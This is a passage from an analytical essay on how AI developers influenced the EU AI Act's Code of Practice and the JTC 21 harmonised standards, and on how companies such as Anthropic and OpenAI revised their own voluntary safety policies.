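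Developers also repeatedly argued that proposals for publication, near-miss reports and compulsory external assessment went beyond the AI Act. A legal minimum should stop negotiators from agreeing to requirements that are too weak, but here the Act also helped developers argue that the Code shouldn't exceed that minimum. The argument has some force, since the Code exists to show how to comply with the Act and its drafters had no mandate to pass new laws. But the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is broad, and external testing can be a reasonable way to meet it even if the Act never explicitly makes it compulsory.

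OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several other developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will interpret words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". Much depends on that interpretation because the Code sets few fixed limits.

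### What the drafts can't show

As with the sustainability standards, comparing drafts from the first one onward misses any concessions companies had already won. Companies met the chairs before the first draft appeared, and the leading ones had already published safety frameworks that the chairs could use as models. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and promises.

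Drafters can delete a requirement for reasons other than pressure. The first draft required the report that a developer sent to the AI Office to match the one it had used internally to decide on a release. This could have stopped companies from giving regulators a more favorable account than they gave their own managers, but some commenters warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the rule and instead asked developers to include the reasoning behind their decisions. The new rule is formally weaker, but it may produce more honest research inside companies. Someone would have to study how companies behave to find out.

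Unchanged text can also be misleading, because a clause may have stayed in the second draft without being debated. Oliver and colleagues had about three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second, and they warned that they might not have got round to some of the parts they left unchanged.

### The argument over ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 had earlier faced a version of the same problem when it had to decide whether to start from something companies already used. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it for the AI Act's quality management requirements.

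There was a good case for doing so, because the text was finished and a new European standard would take years. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that most international AI standards had few users, but that companies such as Anthropic and Infosys were beginning to use this one. A company that sells in many countries would rather run one management system than several. World trade rules also encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

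The standard and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation usually judges that effect against its own objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants because they have a disability. Hardly any will learn why, so the company is unlikely to face a lawsuit or bad publicity. If it considers only its own objectives, it can reasonably call the risk low. The Act requires the company to consider the harm to the applicants, who lose the job whether or not they learn why.

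ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a conscientious company could use it to find this problem. But it leaves the company more freedom to decide how much the problem matters. Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, also includes duties to public authorities, such as reporting serious incidents and having a strategy for complying with the law. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, which is why JTC 21 wrote EN 18286.

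However, from November 2025 to February 2026, national bodies considered adopting the companies' preferred standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unchanged as a European standard alongside EN 18286. Companies could use both, but JTC 21 intended only EN 18286 to help them show compliance with Article 17.

JTC 21 chose a text that was procedurally stricter than the international standard it could have adopted. This is one of the clearest cases in European AI standards of large developers failing to get what they wanted. The Commission's view was probably decisive, because a standard that didn't cover the Act's requirements couldn't have given companies the full presumption of conformity they were hoping for. This gave supporters of a European text a strong answer to the argument that adopting the international standard would be quicker.

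### Small groups for late standards

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small drafting group to finish six of JTC 21's most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC, the group would then send each draft to its working group "for information and final comments" before the public Enquiry.

Under this fast track, working group members could still comment but had much less power to hold up a clause. In the earlier bargaining example, removing the vetoes would let the small group choose a level well above or well below what everyone could accept, depending on who was in the group.

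People disagreed about why the standards were late. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, as ETUC reported. JTC 21 said, in a presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that the subject was complex and new, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. A small group of experienced people is a sensible response to all of these problems. It would help less if the delay came from disagreement over how strict the rules should be, since the losing side could raise the same objections again at the Enquiry.

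The decision angered people inside the committee. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that several members warned it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the old process. These people knew the drafts well, so their warning deserves attention, but they were also losing control of texts they had worked on for years and might have objected to any new group of drafters.

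#### What the standards ask for

CMS says the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which include some of the Act's hardest substantive questions. The next table shows what ETUC's December 2025 descriptions covered.

| Subject | What the draft was meant to provide |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | Requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight |
| Trustworthiness, part 2 | Requirements on accuracy and robustness |
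| Datasets | Ways to measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct |
| Bias | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias |
| Computer vision | Methods for measuring the quality of a system's results |

These descriptions include measurement methods but no passing scores. A shared method for measuring accuracy is still useful, since a hospital could use the results to compare two products fairly. But if the standard doesn't set a minimum, the developer or the customer has to decide what is good enough.

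According to its description, the bias standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", as judged by their own specification of the system. If a developer specified that its recruitment tool should treat men and women equally but didn't mention age, the developer might try to argue that bias against older applicants was outside the standard. The description also refers to the context of the AI Act, which should limit that argument, and the finished text may rule it out completely. The Commission ought to check whether it does before giving the standard legal effect.

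To finish the risk management standard sooner, Working Group 2 set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026. A catalogue would help a small developer notice hazards it hadn't thought of. Postponing it doesn't weaken any requirement in the standard, but a developer may now meet the same requirement less well. Even without the catalogue, the group had more than 400 requests from members to reconsider parts of the draft. It hoped to finish in mid-December 2025, but the Enquiry didn't begin until May 2026.

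EN 18286, the procedural standard on quality management, provides little evidence about the effect of the small drafting group. Its Enquiry began within weeks of the October decision, so a working group had already written the draft under the old procedure.

#### Whether fewer authors wrote stricter rules

Nobody outside JTC 21 can properly determine how the switch to a small group affected the requirements in the six delayed standards, because the earlier drafts are confidential. Even with both sets of drafts, a researcher would have trouble separating the small group's effect from that of closer supervision by the Commission. At the November 2025 plenary, Commission officials confirmed that they would assess every standard in the Commission's request before its Enquiry, instead of waiting for a finished text. They had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found that it needed several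 improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafters then began a thorough rewrite. If the later drafts turn out stricter, that may be due more to the officials than to the smaller group.

The Code gives some evidence that a few authors can keep strict rules in a text despite pressure from the companies that must follow them. Its nine safety authors went from a first draft to a final text in eight months and kept external evaluation compulsory. But the AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the result, whereas CEN and CENELEC asked for experts who were already active, and these experts often worked for affected companies. The Code's authors also made the final decisions on comments, while in JTC 21 national bodies can reject a small drafting group's text. The Code is therefore not evidence that any small group would write stricter rules.

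### Rules that developers write alone

AI companies can also change their own safety policies without asking anyone. In a comprehensive rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

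The rewrite also added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's own account of the policy (2026). Outsiders may learn more from them about the company's plans and the dangers it sees in its models. But Anthropic weakened a substantive commitment while strengthening procedural ones. Committees easily make the same trade, though no committee forced Anthropic to make this one.

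Anthropic's reason is understandable, because a developer that stops while its rivals carry on may lose money and influence without making the world much safer. This supports a rule that covers all developers. It also means that competition may lead a company to abandon a promise it made alone.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework. Three months later, the Code kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory must assess. On this subject, a process with many commenters and independent authors produced a broader requirement than OpenAI had chosen for itself.

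The framework still led OpenAI to restrict a product. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and said it would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company's own policy can therefore be more than publicity. But the framework gave nobody outside OpenAI the power to make it apply that label, and OpenAI could have rewritten the definition of "Critical" instead.

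Companies have also made new promises together. That same month, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

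The accord has wider support among the largest American developers than the EU's Code, because it includes Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. It also calls for outside scrutiny, which some in the industry had called burdensome in Europe. But Trump described it as only "morally binding", and no court can enforce it. Its auditors may have as little power to change a company's behaviour as those of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

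The Code doesn't stop a company from changing its policy either, but it makes the change harder to hide. Samwald and colleagues' final text requires a signatory that updates its safety framework to record what it changed and why, and to give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. The signatory must also keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". If a developer drops a promise because its rivals made none, the AI Office can ask whether the new framework is still state-of-the-art. That check will provide less assurance if the other leading developers have dropped the same promise.
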